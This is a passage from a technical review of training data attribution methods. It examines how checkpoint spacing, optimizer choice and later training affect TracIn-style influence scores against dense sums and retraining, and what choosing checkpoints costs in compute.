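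Researchers measured the effect of checkpoints by scoring 100 test images with both the dense sum and TracInCP, varying which checkpoints TracInCP used. A single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the dense sum than the last checkpoint did. Adding checkpoints raised the correlation, especially when they came from stretches where the loss was falling fast. Their explanation is that the loss flattens late in training, so late gradients are small.

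Training used each of these digit images many times throughout the run, so it made sense to look for the most informative checkpoints. That choice isn't available for a document that pretraining uses only once.

In another test on MNIST, the labels of 10% of the training images were changed, and all the images were ranked by self-influence. The dense sum found the mislabelled images slightly faster than TracInCP did with every thirtieth checkpoint, starting from the twentieth. If one checkpoint was saved per epoch, TracInCP used five checkpoints from a run of 140 epochs.

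A coarse sum is more likely to suffice for this task than for scoring influence between two different examples, though, because an image's self-influence tends to stay large until the network learns the image's label. The network ended with 89.94% accuracy on training labels of which 10% were wrong, so it had probably learned few of the wrong ones. In that case, most checkpoints would have picked out much the same images.

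For the larger CIFAR-10 classifier, Garima and colleagues compared checkpoints with each other, not with a dense sum. The mislabelled images in the top 10% by self-influence came from a different mix of classes at epochs 30, 150 and 270, probably because the network learns different classes at different times. Despite these differences, TracInCP, which summed over nine checkpoints, ranked more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the top fifth.

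### Replaying parts of Pythia's training

Nishida and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence for language models. They replayed three 1,000-step intervals of the deduplicated Pythia model with 70 million weights and saved the weights at every step. At each step they sampled 100 training sequences from the batch and scored every sequence twice, once with the weights at that step and once with only the checkpoints at the two ends of the interval. This gave 100,000 pairs of scores per interval:

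| Interval | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.622 | 0.592 |
| Steps 10,000 to 11,000 | 0.808 | 0.811 |
| Steps 100,000 to 101,000 | 0.950 | 0.947 |

A linear fit to the checkpoint scores explains 39% of the variance in the exact scores in the early interval, 65% in the middle one and 90% in the late one. These percentages are the squared Pearson correlations between the two sets of scores.

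They also mark all the correlations as significantly different from zero, but with 100,000 independent pairs, even a correlation of 0.01 would be significant.

About 78% of Pythia's learning rate, summed over all steps, falls between steps 11,000 and 100,000, where the experiment tested no intervals. If agreement improves steadily, correlations there should lie between 0.81 and 0.95.

The experiment also kept the spacing fixed at 1,000 steps, so it shows how well that spacing works at different times in training but not how much closer checkpoints would help. The saved weights could also be used to measure this. Each correlation in the table pools sequences from 0 to 999 steps after the earlier checkpoint. Computing the correlation separately for each distance would show how quickly a checkpoint goes out of date.

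### A score based on the final weights

These correlations are not for TracIn. Nishida and colleagues wanted a measure of influence that doesn't depend on choosing a test example, so they measured progress toward the final weights of the run. If $w_T$ is the final weight vector, the progress at step $t$ is the fall in squared distance to it:

$$\|w_T-w_t\|^2-\|w_T-w_{t+1}\|^2$$

Suppose a model has one weight, its final value is 1, and a step moves it from 0.4 to 0.5. The squared distance to the final value falls from 0.36 to 0.25, so the step's progress is 0.11. When the progress of all steps is added up, the intermediate terms cancel, as with TracInIdeal, and the total is the squared distance between the initial and final weights.

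Nishida and colleagues divide a step's progress among the sequences in its batch by assuming SGD. After some rearrangement, and leaving out the batch size, the exact score of a sequence $z$ is

$$-2\eta_t\,g_t(z)\cdot\Big(w_T-\frac{w_t+w_{t+1}}{2}\Big).$$

The score is positive if a step on $z$ would move the weights toward their final values. For an interval between checkpoints $c$ and $c'$, the coarse version is

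$$-2\eta_t\,g_c(z)\cdot\Big(w_T-\frac{w_c+w_{c'}}{2}\Big).$$

Both versions use the step's true learning rate $\eta_t$. The coarse version takes the training gradient from the earlier checkpoint and measures the direction to the final weights from the midpoint between the two checkpoints.

The connection with TracIn is fairly close. If the loss on a test example were the squared distance to the final weights, its gradient would be $-2(w_T-w_t)$, and the TracIn product would match the exact score except for the half-step in the bracket. That half-step accounts for the curvature of the squared distance, so the exact score has no linearization error. The comparison has no visit mismatch either, because each sequence gets a score only for the interval that used it. The remaining error is displacement error, the part that depends on checkpoint spacing.

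There are two reasons to expect lower correlations for TracIn itself. The first is that the direction to the final weights changes smoothly. When the weights move, it changes by exactly the same amount, which is usually small compared with the remaining distance. A test gradient passes through the whole network and can change sharply after a small move. Both gradients in TracIn can change this way, but only the training gradient can in Nishida and colleagues' score.

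The other reason is that measuring the direction from halfway between two checkpoints is usually more accurate than measuring it from one end. TracInCP takes the test gradient from a single checkpoint, so it lacks this correction. The nearest equivalent would be to average the test gradients from both checkpoints.

Nishida and colleagues also computed a TracIn-style score, using a larger Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights. They multiplied the gradients of training sequences by the gradient of the average loss on held-out text from one of four subject areas, such as science or literature. Under the distance-based score, which measures progress toward the final weights, literature was relatively prominent early in training, and science and technology became more so later. The TracIn-style rankings depended on the subject of the held-out text and didn't consistently show this shift. They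 tested only the distance-based score against replayed steps, so its correlations are evidence about TracIn only by analogy.

The test also can't detect the error from ignoring Adam, because the exact and coarse scores both treat a sequence's contribution as a plain SGD step. A correlation of 0.950 means that the checkpoints reproduced the dense SGD-style score well, but both scores could still be wrong about the sequence's effect. The test is worth repeating with preconditioned gradients. The correlation could rise or fall, since the weights that preconditioning scales down may be more or less stable than the rest.

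It is also unclear how well the approximation works for larger models. The researchers applied their score to six model sizes, up to 12 billion weights, but tested the approximation only on the smallest. The smaller relative weight changes that Srinivasan Ashok found in larger models should make the approximation more accurate, but they don't determine how fast the gradients change.

### Contribution does not follow the learning rate

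Nishida and colleagues also tracked the average score over the training run of the 1.4-billion-weight model. It peaked around step 40,000, when the learning rate had fallen to about 85% of its maximum, and then declined gradually. If the learning rate determined how much each sequence contributed, the average would have peaked around step 1,430, at the end of warmup.

The share of sequences with negative scores also changed, staying at about 0 to 1% for most of the first 70,000 steps, then rising to roughly 6% around step 90,000 and 8 to 10% near the end. The learning rate fell smoothly throughout this period, but it is always positive, so it can't change the sign of a score. The increase in negative scores must have come from the direction of the gradients.

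In a coarse sum, weighting each interval by the correct sum of its learning rates accounts for how far the steps could move the model, but one still has to measure whether they moved it in a useful direction.

Scores would decline late in the run even if late data were as useful as ever for reducing the loss on some test example, because the score multiplies each gradient by the remaining distance to the final weights, which must shrink to zero by the end. The early part of the curve is also uncertain, because it comes from the coarse formula, which was least accurate in the early interval of the replay test.

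The average contribution was highest in the middle of the run for five of the six model sizes, but for the 160-million-weight model it was high both early and late.

### What a correlation can hide

Because both correlations ignore scale, coarse scores can correlate perfectly with dense ones and still be far too large. This doesn't affect the ranking of documents within one interval, but it matters when estimating how much of a loss reduction a document caused or comparing scores with measured losses.

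Guu and colleagues used TracInCP to predict how the loss on test examples would change during fine-tuning. The predicted curves often had a reasonable shape but the wrong size. They attributed the error to TracInCP's assumption that the model is trained with SGD, because language-model fine-tuning typically uses optimizers such as Adam that take steps of a very different size. They had to multiply the predictions by a correction factor fitted to the true losses.

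Scale errors are more dangerous when they differ between intervals. Suppose the coarse scores are double what they should be between steps 1,000 and 2,000 but correct between steps 100,000 and 101,000. The correlation within each interval would not show the problem, but an early document with a true score of 3 would get a 6 and outrank a late document with a true score of 4. Nishida and colleagues report a separate correlation for each interval, so their test can't rule this out. Anyone ranking documents from the whole run should compare the average coarse and dense scores in each replayed interval, as well as the correlations.

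Averaging correlations over several intervals can also suggest moderate agreement when no single interval shows it. In another experiment, Nishida and colleagues replaced the final weights in their score with the weights from step 120,000 and compared the new rankings with the old ones in five intervals. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.566. The rankings probably agreed closely in the four intervals before step 120,000. They were probably nearly reversed in the fifth, at step 130,000, because moving toward the new target from there meant going back to earlier weights.

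Correlations also say little about the top of a ranking. Most sequences have middling scores, and they dominate both measures, while people who use influence scores usually look at only the top few documents. If the coarse and dense scores followed a joint bell curve, the correlations from the replay test would imply these overlaps:

| Pearson correlation | Overlap in the top 5% | Overlap in the top 0.1% |
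| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.622 | 32% | 10% |
| 0.808 | 50% | 27% |
| 0.950 | 74% | 59% |

Even at 0.950, about a quarter of the sequences in the dense top 5% would be missing from the coarse top 5%. At 0.622, nine out of ten sequences in the dense top 0.1% would be missing from the coarse top 0.1%. A Pythia interval contains about a million sequences, so even the top 0.1% is about a thousand sequences, far more than anyone would read.

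Real scores may not follow a bell curve. If a few sequences are near-duplicates of the test example, their scores may be so high that both methods rank them at the top, and the overlap among the top scores would be higher than in the table. The overlap would be lower if the highest coarse scores come mostly from gradients that happened to be large at the checkpoint. Once both sets of scores exist, the actual overlap could be reported without computing any more scores, and that would show how far it differs from the table.

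### More checkpoints in downstream tasks

A coarse sum may differ a good deal from the dense sum and still find mislabelled images, so success at a task does not show that the two sums agree. A dense sum may also fail at a task for reasons unrelated to checkpoints.

Guu and colleagues' experiments show the second case. They fine-tuned T0, a language model with 3 billion weights, on two small tasks. In COPA the model chooses the more plausible continuation of a text, and in RTE it decides whether one sentence follows from another. Each run used 64 examples and lasted 64 steps. The researchers used influence scores to predict the final loss on each test example in ten new runs, and compared the predicted order of the test examples with the true one. The table gives the Spearman correlations:

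| Task | TracInCP, 10 checkpoints | TracInCP, every step of 20 runs | Actual loss changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COPA | 0.448 | 0.469 | 0.786 |
| RTE | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.543 |

Going from 10 checkpoints to all 1,280 steps of 20 runs made almost no difference. The gain of 0.021 on COPA is much smaller than the reported spread of about 0.08, and on RTE both versions were close to useless. The comparison also changed the number of runs, but the combined effect was so small that neither change can have helped much unless the other did harm.

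The version with every step also differs from the usual dense sum because it is an all-checkpoint score, which counts steps that did not use the example. The last column of the table comes from a method that estimates each example's effect from the loss changes at the steps that used it. Its much better results suggest that the gradient approximation was the bottleneck, and Guu and colleagues draw the same conclusion. The SGD assumption and the inclusion of steps that did not use the example could both have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

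Inane, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Data Selection*, varied the number of checkpoints in a method for choosing a small training set. At each checkpoint, the method compares the average gradient of a candidate subset with that of all the data. It then swaps examples in and out of the subset to bring the two averages closer. The researchers selected subsets using 1, 4, 10, 15 or 20 checkpoints from a 300-epoch run, then retrained image classifiers on those subsets and measured their accuracy.

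The number of checkpoints had no consistent effect on accuracy. One classifier trained on 10% of CIFAR-10 reached 69.6% with a single checkpoint from the first epoch and 69.9% with 20 checkpoints, while accuracy typically varied by about a point between random seeds. There was also no consistent effect with two other network designs and a second dataset. Inane and colleagues therefore used one early checkpoint in their main experiments.

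That was a sensible shortcut for their purpose, but it is poor evidence that one checkpoint gives accurate influence scores. In a related experiment with the same classifier and subset size, randomly chosen subsets reached 71.7%. If random selection does at least as well as the method, performance on the task is a poor measure of how good the gradient estimates are. The method also scores subsets rather than single examples, and averaging over thousands of images removes much of the error that would affect an individual TracIn score.

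Their work also shows how outliers can inflate a Pearson correlation. Across subsets from several selection methods, the gradient mismatch correlated at 0.98 with the accuracy lost by training on the subset. Subsets from one method, EL2N, had by far the largest mismatch and reached only about 30% accuracy. Among three other methods, which all reached about 72%, the one with the largest mismatch had slightly the highest accuracy, though the difference was within the noise. The measure therefore seems to be of little use for ranking decent subsets, although it does identify very bad ones.

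Checkpoint timing mattered much more in the experiments reported in *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023). The TRAK attribution method treats a trained network as approximately linear in its weights. The researchers measured the rank correlation between the outputs predicted from its scores and the actual outputs of models retrained on random subsets of CIFAR-10. With 100 separately trained models, the correlation was 0.100 when training stopped after one epoch, 0.265 after ten and 0.308 after 25. First-epoch gradients were good enough for Inane and colleagues' subsets, but here they gave a correlation about two-thirds lower than gradients from epoch 25.

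Park and colleagues also tested whether checkpoints from the same run could replace separately trained models. They kept the total at 100 checkpoints and varied the number of runs they came from. The rank correlation was 0.355 with 100 runs, 0.350 with ten and 0.329 with five. Late checkpoints from a few runs therefore did almost as well as the final checkpoints of many runs, with a small fraction of the training. Because the total never changed, this result doesn't show whether fewer than 100 checkpoints would have been enough.

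Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) compared one checkpoint with several more directly in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*. They tested TracInCP and a plain gradient product at the final checkpoint on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, again using retrained models as the standard. For a model fine-tuned on paintings, TracInCP raised the rank correlation from 0.160 to 0.178 on held-out images and from 0.102 to 0.139 on generated ones. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, neither method's correlation exceeded 0.02.

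Zheng and colleagues also varied how many noise levels they averaged over when computing each gradient. On the held-out paintings, going from 10 levels to 100 raised TracInCP's correlation from 0.097 to 0.178, more than four times the gain from adding checkpoints. The single-checkpoint score improved by a similar amount. For that model, most of the avoidable error came from noisy gradients at each checkpoint rather than from having too few checkpoints.

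## Would a sum over every step predict the effect of retraining?

A sum over every step generally would not predict the effect of retraining. TracIn adds up the reductions in test loss at the steps that train on an example, while the retraining effect is the difference in the finished model. Later training can erase or amplify what the model learned from the example, and TracIn has no term for either.

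A sum over every step matches the effect of retraining only at the end of a run. With one example per batch, skipping the last step leaves the weights as they were before it, so the effect of retraining without the last example equals its TracInIdeal score. The earlier an example is used, the more the two can differ.

### Following an example to the end

Suppose an SGD run uses $z$ once, at step $s$, in a batch of $b$ examples. A second run leaves $z$ out of that step but otherwise uses the same batches in the same order. Let $\delta_t$ be the weights of the second run minus those of the first. Right after step $s$, the second run lacks the move that $z$ contributed, so

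$$\delta_{s+1}=\frac{\eta_s}{b}\,g_s(z).$$

At each later step, both runs use the same batch but start from slightly different weights, so their gradients differ. To first order the difference is $H_t\delta_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the batch loss. Both runs subtract their gradient times the learning rate, which gives

$$\delta_{t+1}\approx\delta_t-\eta_tH_t\delta_t=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,\delta_t.$$

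Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Repeating this up to the final weights $w_T$, and multiplying by the test gradient there, gives the estimated rise in the final test loss when $z$ is missing:

$$\frac{\eta_s}{b}\;g_T(z')^\top\Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\Big]\,g_s(z)$$

This is SGD-influence, which Hara, Nitanda and Maehara introduced in 2019. Unlike the TracIn term, it uses the test gradient at the end of training and includes the product in brackets, the propagation factor.

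In the one-weight model, the effect of an early step fades. TracIn gives the first of the 1,000 copies a score of 1, but each of the 999 later steps multiplies the shift caused by that copy by 0.999, which leaves 0.368 of it. The test gradient also falls to 0.368 of its initial value, so the retraining effect is 0.368 × 0.368, or 0.135. No training follows the last copy, so its TracIn score and retraining effect are both 0.135.

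Every copy has the same retraining effect, 0.135, because leaving out any one of them leaves the same 999 multiplications. The dense sum still ranks the copies from first to last and overstates the effect of the first sevenfold.

The loss of a real network curves differently in different directions. In a direction with constant curvature $h$, the factors multiply to roughly $\exp(-h\sum_t\eta_t)$, so how much a shift fades depends on the sum of the remaining learning rates. For Pythia, the rates after warmup add up to about 77,900 times the peak rate. If Pythia had used SGD, and the peak rate times the curvature were 0.00001, about 46% of a shift from the end of warmup would survive to the end of training, and 68% of a shift from step 42,500. With a hundred times the curvature, almost nothing of either shift would remain. A shift doesn't fade in a flat direction, and it grows in a direction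 where the loss curves downwards.

Adam can make a disturbance's effect on the weights grow before it fades. Liu and Li (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, analysed a simplified AdamW run with one weight and fixed coefficients. A disturbance that starts in the first moment reaches the weight one step later. After another step, its effect on the weight is $a+\beta_1$ times as large, where $a$ is the factor by which a step directly multiplies a difference in the weight. With $a=0.999$ and $\beta_1=0.9$, the effect nearly doubles. This growth can happen even if every disturbance eventually dies out.

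### How errors build up along the path

SGD-influence is itself a first-order estimate. In the same experiments they used to compare optimizers, Deng and colleagues found that its errors tend to grow with the learning rate and the number of steps that remain. The table gives the Spearman correlations between estimated and true effects for a small, fully connected network trained on handwritten digits for 78 steps. In both columns, the estimate is based on the optimizer the run used.

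| Learning rate | Trained with SGD | Trained with AdamW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.349 | 0.043 |
| 0.001 | 0.707 | 0.205 |
| 0.0001 | 0.939 | 0.294 |
| 0.00001 | 0.968 | 0.786 |
| 0.000001 | 0.969 | 0.948 |

The results at the lowest learning rates are less impressive than they look, because the weights hardly move in 78 such steps. With almost no path to model, a dense sum for the right optimizer should do nearly as well. The trend also did not hold for a convolutional network trained with SGD, where the correlation peaked at 0.808 with a rate of 0.001 and was about 0.6 at lower rates.

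Their GPT-2 experiments show the effect of a longer run. With the same batch size and text length, twice as many text blocks meant twice as many steps:

| Learning rate | 48 steps | 96 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.672 | 0.327 |
| 0.00005 | 0.787 | 0.471 |
| 0.00001 | 0.810 | 0.785 |

Doubling the length of the training run halved the correlation at the highest learning rate but barely changed it at the lowest. The longer run also contained more data, so length may not be the only cause. But Deng and colleagues saw the same pattern within single runs on the digits, where the estimates improved towards the end of training. AdamW-influence ranked examples within the same batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested when the batch was used just before the end.

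Once the estimate matched the optimizer, nearly all the remaining error came from the predicted change to the final weights. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts the size of this error for each example without retraining. Its predictions correlated with the true error at between 0.83 and 0.89, so it could help identify unreliable scores.

In another experiment, they chose training data during the run by predicting how each candidate would affect the validation loss $K$ steps later. With $K=0$, this is close to what TracIn estimates. A larger $K$ captures more of an example's later effect but accumulates more error. Of the four values of $K$ they tried, 5 worked best at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Since 25 was the largest value they tried, a larger one might have worked better at 0.0001.

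Checkpoint spacing did not contribute to these errors, because the estimates used data from every training step. Pythia's run is about 1,500 times as long as the longer GPT-2 run, so a first-order estimate over Pythia's full run would probably be much worse.

### Propagation from six checkpoints

SGD-influence needs the curvature as well as the weights at every step, so it is even less practical than a dense TracIn sum. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) approximates SGD-influence from a few checkpoints. Its method, SOURCE, divides training into segments and assumes that the gradients and Hessians within each segment come from a fixed distribution, so an average gradient and an average Hessian can represent the whole segment.

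One dimension is enough to show what this adds to TracIn. Take a segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ and curvature $h$, and suppose an example has the same gradient throughout and could appear at any step. Adding up what survives to the end of the segment from each possible visit gives the gradient times

$$\eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(1-\eta h)^k=\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^K}{h}.$$

A TracIn score that sums over every checkpoint uses $\eta K$ in place of this expression, as if the effect of each step never faded. With $\eta h=0.001$ and 1,000 steps, $\eta K$ is 1.58 times too large. The shift shrinks further in later segments, at a rate set by each segment's curvature.

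For a very long segment, the expression approaches $1/h$. In many dimensions, this becomes the inverse Hessian, the correction used by influence functions. That older method needs only the final weights, but it assumes that training has converged and doesn't account for when an example appeared. SOURCE gives roughly the same results as influence functions for a fully converged model, but it also works for unfinished training and for training in several stages.

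Bae and colleagues report that SOURCE, using six checkpoints, predicted the effect of retraining without groups of examples better than existing methods did, in tasks ranging from regression to language modelling. This suggests that better modelling of what happens between checkpoints can help more than adding checkpoints. But SOURCE also accounts for the optimizer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spacing.

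Deng and colleagues compared TracIn with AdamW-influence, a propagated score, in a data-selection test. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on the half of an instruction dataset that each method selected, then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 2.15 with TracIn's selection and 1.96 with AdamW-influence's. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, the difference was smaller, at 1.96 for TracIn and 1.87 for AdamW-influence. AdamW-influence models both Adam and the later training, so either could explain its advantage. Deng and colleagues also did not vary TracIn's checkpoints.

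### How researchers score a method against retraining

The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced. The researchers draw random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training data, often half of it each, and retrain a model on each subset. An attribution method predicts how well each model will do on a test example by adding up the scores of the training examples in the subset. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the results:

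$$\text{LDS}(z')=\text{Spearman}_{j}\Big(\sum_{z\in S_j}\tau(z,z'),\;F(z',S_j)\Big)$$

Here $\tau$ is the method's score, and $F$ is the retrained model's performance on $z'$ (for example, its negative loss), averaged over several random seeds. The researchers then average the LDS over many test examples. TRAK's correlations with retrained CIFAR-10 models, reported earlier, are averaged LDS values.

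A low LDS can reflect noisy retraining as well as a poor method. For *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, the researchers trained classifiers on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, with 40 seeds for each half. For a typical test image, the variance due to the seed was 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of data. If this ratio is $\lambda$ and each subset gets $R$ seeds, noise multiplies a Pearson correlation by

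$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

With five seeds per subset, even a perfect method would therefore reach only about 0.77 on CIFAR-10. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, the ratio was 0.39, so a perfect method would reach 0.96.

The researchers also tested TracInCP, but they kept the number of checkpoints fixed for each model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spacing. They also tested EK-FAC on GPT-2, which approximates influence functions and needs no intermediate checkpoints. It reached an LDS of 0.464 using the final weights of ten models. So for short fine-tuning runs, a method can predict the effect of retraining moderately well without following the training path.

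### Short windows and full runs

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested a more exact form of propagation, using Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC method (2025). MAGIC works backwards through every optimizer step, including Adam's moments, to compute how a tiny change in each training example's weight would affect the final test loss. This derivative is exact, but using it to predict the effect of removing an example completely is still a first-order approximation.

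Lee and colleagues trained language models with 86 and 152 million weights on web text and synthetic arithmetic. The test problems combined two operations in an order absent from the arithmetic data. For the larger model, they continued training for a window of 100 steps from each of four checkpoints. They then repeated each window 48 times from the same checkpoint, removing a different random 1% of the text blocks each time but keeping the data order. The median LDS over eight test problems was 0.86 in one window and 0.99 in the other three.

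The smaller model's full run took 30,518 steps. As MAGIC worked backwards through it, the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. That compounds to a factor of at least $10^{53}$, too large for ordinary 32-bit numbers, and 45% of the scores overflowed. When Lee and colleagues capped the derivative's size along the way, all the scores were finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs.

Each of those two values comes from 12 retrained subsets, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.7. The scores are also no longer exact derivatives because of the cap. Even so, at a growth rate of 0.45% per step, the effect of a tiny change doubles about every 150 steps, whereas in the one-weight model it fades. Real differences between two runs can't keep growing at that rate, so over a long enough run a first-order estimate stops describing them.

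The LDS also fell as the number of steps grew across windows of intermediate length. For the smaller model, with 256 text blocks per step, it was between 0.57 and 0.94 at 100 steps, 0.28 at 200 and −0.08 at 400. Batch size also affected the results, and Lee and colleagues caution that it often changed together with the number of steps.

They scored the same removals with a plain gradient product at each window's starting checkpoint, which is essentially TracIn with one checkpoint:

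| Model | Plain gradient product, LDS |
| --- | --- |
| 86 million weights, four windows | −0.08 to 0.10 |
| 152 million weights, two windows | 0.13 and 0.21 |

MAGIC reached 0.57 to 0.99 on the same removals. The checkpoint was less than 100 steps from any visit, a tenth of the usual Pythia interval, so wide spacing alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the plain product also ignores Adam and all later training, and Lee and colleagues did not try gradient products at every step, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spacing. Summing gradient products at every one of those 100 steps, with and without preconditioning, would separate the causes.

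Even a score that perfectly predicts a document's effect in one training run may be a poor guide to its effect in another. When Lee and colleagues scored the same text blocks after changing the seed, batch size or optimizer, the correlations between the rankings were at most 0.09. Differences between kinds of text were much more stable.

### TracIn in a pretraining test

The retraining test in *GRASP* (Min, Chen and Li, 2026) is closer to ordinary pretraining. They retrained a model with 50 million weights on subsets of a pool of 10 billion tokens of web text, and compared the predicted and actual losses on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. TracIn's average correlation was 0.174, and its best was 0.223. TRAK averaged 0.118, and a word-overlap search averaged 0.051.

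Retraining noise doesn't seem to explain TracIn's low score. On one science benchmark, Min and colleagues retrained 30 of the subsets with three new seeds, and TracIn's correlation was 0.216, close to the original 0.223. The version of TracIn they used may partly explain the low score. It used five checkpoints, from step 1,000 to step 8,000, and compared compressed gradients from a small part of the network. Like LESS, it ignored each gradient's length. Min and colleagues did not vary the number or spacing of the checkpoints, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of spacing.

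Min and colleagues' own method, GRASP, averaged a correlation of 0.361 using a single checkpoint. It adds up the relevance scores of the examples in a subset, then adjusts the total for how similar those examples are to each other. The relevance scores alone reached 0.086, half of TracIn's result. When they shuffled the similarities between pairs of examples, the correlation was 0.237, so a good part of the improvement depended on knowing which examples were alike. GRASP had one advantage over TracIn, though, because they tuned the adjustment on separate retraining results.

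### Credit for the past and the effect of removal

TracIn can disagree with retraining without having failed. Garima and colleagues designed it to divide up the loss reduction that training actually produced, and retraining effects generally don't add up to that reduction. They understate the contribution of duplicated examples, because when one copy is removed, the model can still learn most of the same information from the others.

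The 1,000 identical copies show this clearly. The table uses the same units as before and assumes that training skips the steps of the missing copies:

| Copies removed | Actual rise in the final loss | Sum of TracIn scores | Sum of single-copy retraining effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first | 0.135 | 1 | 0.135 |
| Every second copy | 116 | 216 | 68 |
| All 1,000 | 432 | 433 | 135 |

Adding up the effects of removing each copy alone gives a loss reduction of 135, less than a third of the true total. TracIn gets the total almost exactly right but greatly overstates the effect of removing one early copy or half of the data. No fixed score per copy could be right in every row, because the effect of removing a copy depends on how many others remain.

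The same problem appears with real text. On the science benchmark, Min and colleagues varied how much data the retrained models kept. When the models kept 99%, the correlation was 0.210 with or without adjusting for resemblance. When they kept only 20%, the correlation was −0.292 for the plain sum of relevance scores and 0.516 with the adjustment.

Lee and colleagues found a more extreme case. Blocks of worked arithmetic examples had average scores near zero, because strongly helpful and strongly harmful blocks nearly cancelled out. Yet when the researchers removed all of these blocks and trained for eight epochs, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same number of random blocks. Adding up the individual scores would have predicted almost no effect. (The worked examples were also the only training text in the format of the test, which probably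 made them harder to replace.)

However, redundancy doesn't explain every poor result. In the 100-step windows, MAGIC also added up one score per block, yet it predicted the removals well where the plain gradient product failed. TracIn is a reasonable way to divide credit for a finished run among its documents, within the limits of its linearization error. But deciding whether to delete a document requires knowing its retraining effect, and a high TracIn score may only mean that the model learned something from the document early that it would have learned from later documents anyway.

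## Which checkpoints should be used when gradients are expensive?

Each Pythia run processed about 146 million sequences, 1,024 at each of its 143,000 steps. Computing one sequence's gradient takes about as much work as training on it once, so a training run is a convenient unit of cost:

| Task | Gradients | Cost in training runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score every sequence at all 154 checkpoints | 22.6 billion | 154 |
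| Score every sequence at its own interval's checkpoint | 146 million | 1 |
| Score 10,000 shortlisted sequences at all 154 checkpoints | 1.5 million | 0.011 |
| Replay one 1,000-step interval | 1.0 million | 0.007 (1/143) |
| Score 1,000 sampled sequences per interval at their own checkpoint | 153,000 | 0.001 |

Cutting the number of candidate sequences usually saves more compute than cutting the number of checkpoints. Scoring the whole dataset at 15 checkpoints takes as much compute as 15 training runs. Using a fast text search to shortlist 10,000 sequences reduces that to about 1% of a run, even with all 154 checkpoints. The search can miss influential text that shares few words with the test example, so scoring a random sample as well is worthwhile.

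Measured speeds give a rough estimate of the total computing time. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed gradient products for a model with 1.5 billion weights on four H200 GPUs, processing 299 sequences per second, each 512 tokens long. At that speed, one pass over Pythia's 300 billion training tokens would take about 2,200 GPU-hours, and 154 passes, one per checkpoint, would take about 335,000. Pythia's sequences are four times as long, which would change the speed somewhat.

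The table leaves out several sources of computational overhead. Ordinary training needs only the average gradient of a batch, but TracIn needs a separate gradient for each sequence, and processing sequences one at a time uses the hardware inefficiently. The dattri-LLM library reduces this overhead by storing each layer's inputs and the error signals at its outputs, which are smaller than the full gradients. It can compute exact dot products from these without building the gradients themselves.

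Gradients also take a lot of storage. At 16 bits per weight, one gradient of a 1-billion-weight model takes 2 gigabytes, so storing a gradient for every sequence at a single checkpoint would take about 290 petabytes. Random projection shrinks each gradient by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix, which keeps dot products correct on average but adds some noise to every score. With 4,096 numbers per gradient, the gradients from one pass over the data take 1.2 terabytes, and those from 154 passes take 185 terabytes.

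Adam rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so the rescaling has to come before the projection, which mixes many weights into each number. If one instead keeps a random subset of the gradient's entries, the rescaling can come afterward, because each entry still corresponds to a single weight.

### Rules for choosing checkpoints

There is little choice of checkpoints for an own-interval score, because the visit determines which ones are nearby. An all-checkpoint score can use any subset, as long as the interval weights cover the whole run.

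Saving a checkpoint at the end of each epoch ensures that training visits every example once between checkpoints, which suits fine-tuning and small image classifiers. It doesn't help with the standard Pythia models, which stopped training before finishing one epoch.

Even spacing is simple, but it uses many gradients on steps that barely changed the model. Suppose we can compute gradients at only five checkpoints, each representing a fifth of Pythia's training steps. The first fifth accounts for 35% of the summed learning rate and the last for less than 5%, yet both take the same amount of compute to score. If each checkpoint instead represented a fifth of the summed learning rate, the checkpoints would be near steps 9,000, 25,000, 42,000, 64,000 and 97,000.

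Garima and colleagues recommend choosing checkpoints where the loss is falling steadily, and placing them closer together where it falls faster. They advise against using checkpoints from the start of training, when the loss fluctuates, or from after convergence, when gradients are tiny.

The advice about the start is easy to follow for Pythia, because leaving out the ten checkpoints before step 512 saves 6.5% of the gradients and loses almost none of the total weight. The rest of the advice transfers less well. A language model's loss falls fastest in the first few thousand steps, so the rule would put most of the checkpoints there, although the first 3,000 steps used only 2% of the sequences. That placement makes sense for studying early learning but not for ranking documents from the whole run, and Pythia's late gradients also still matter.

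The advice is consistent with the replay results of Nishida and colleagues, in which late checkpoints represented their intervals best. A checkpoint that represents its interval well can cover a longer one, so late training needs fewer checkpoints.

A standard result from survey sampling makes this more precise. Divide the run into stretches. Let $W_s$ be the summed learning rate of stretch $s$, $\sigma_s$ the standard deviation of the gradient product within it, and $n_s$ the number of checkpoints taken from it. If the checkpoints behave like random samples, the variance of the estimated sum is

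$$\sum_s\frac{W_s^2\,\sigma_s^2}{n_s}.$$

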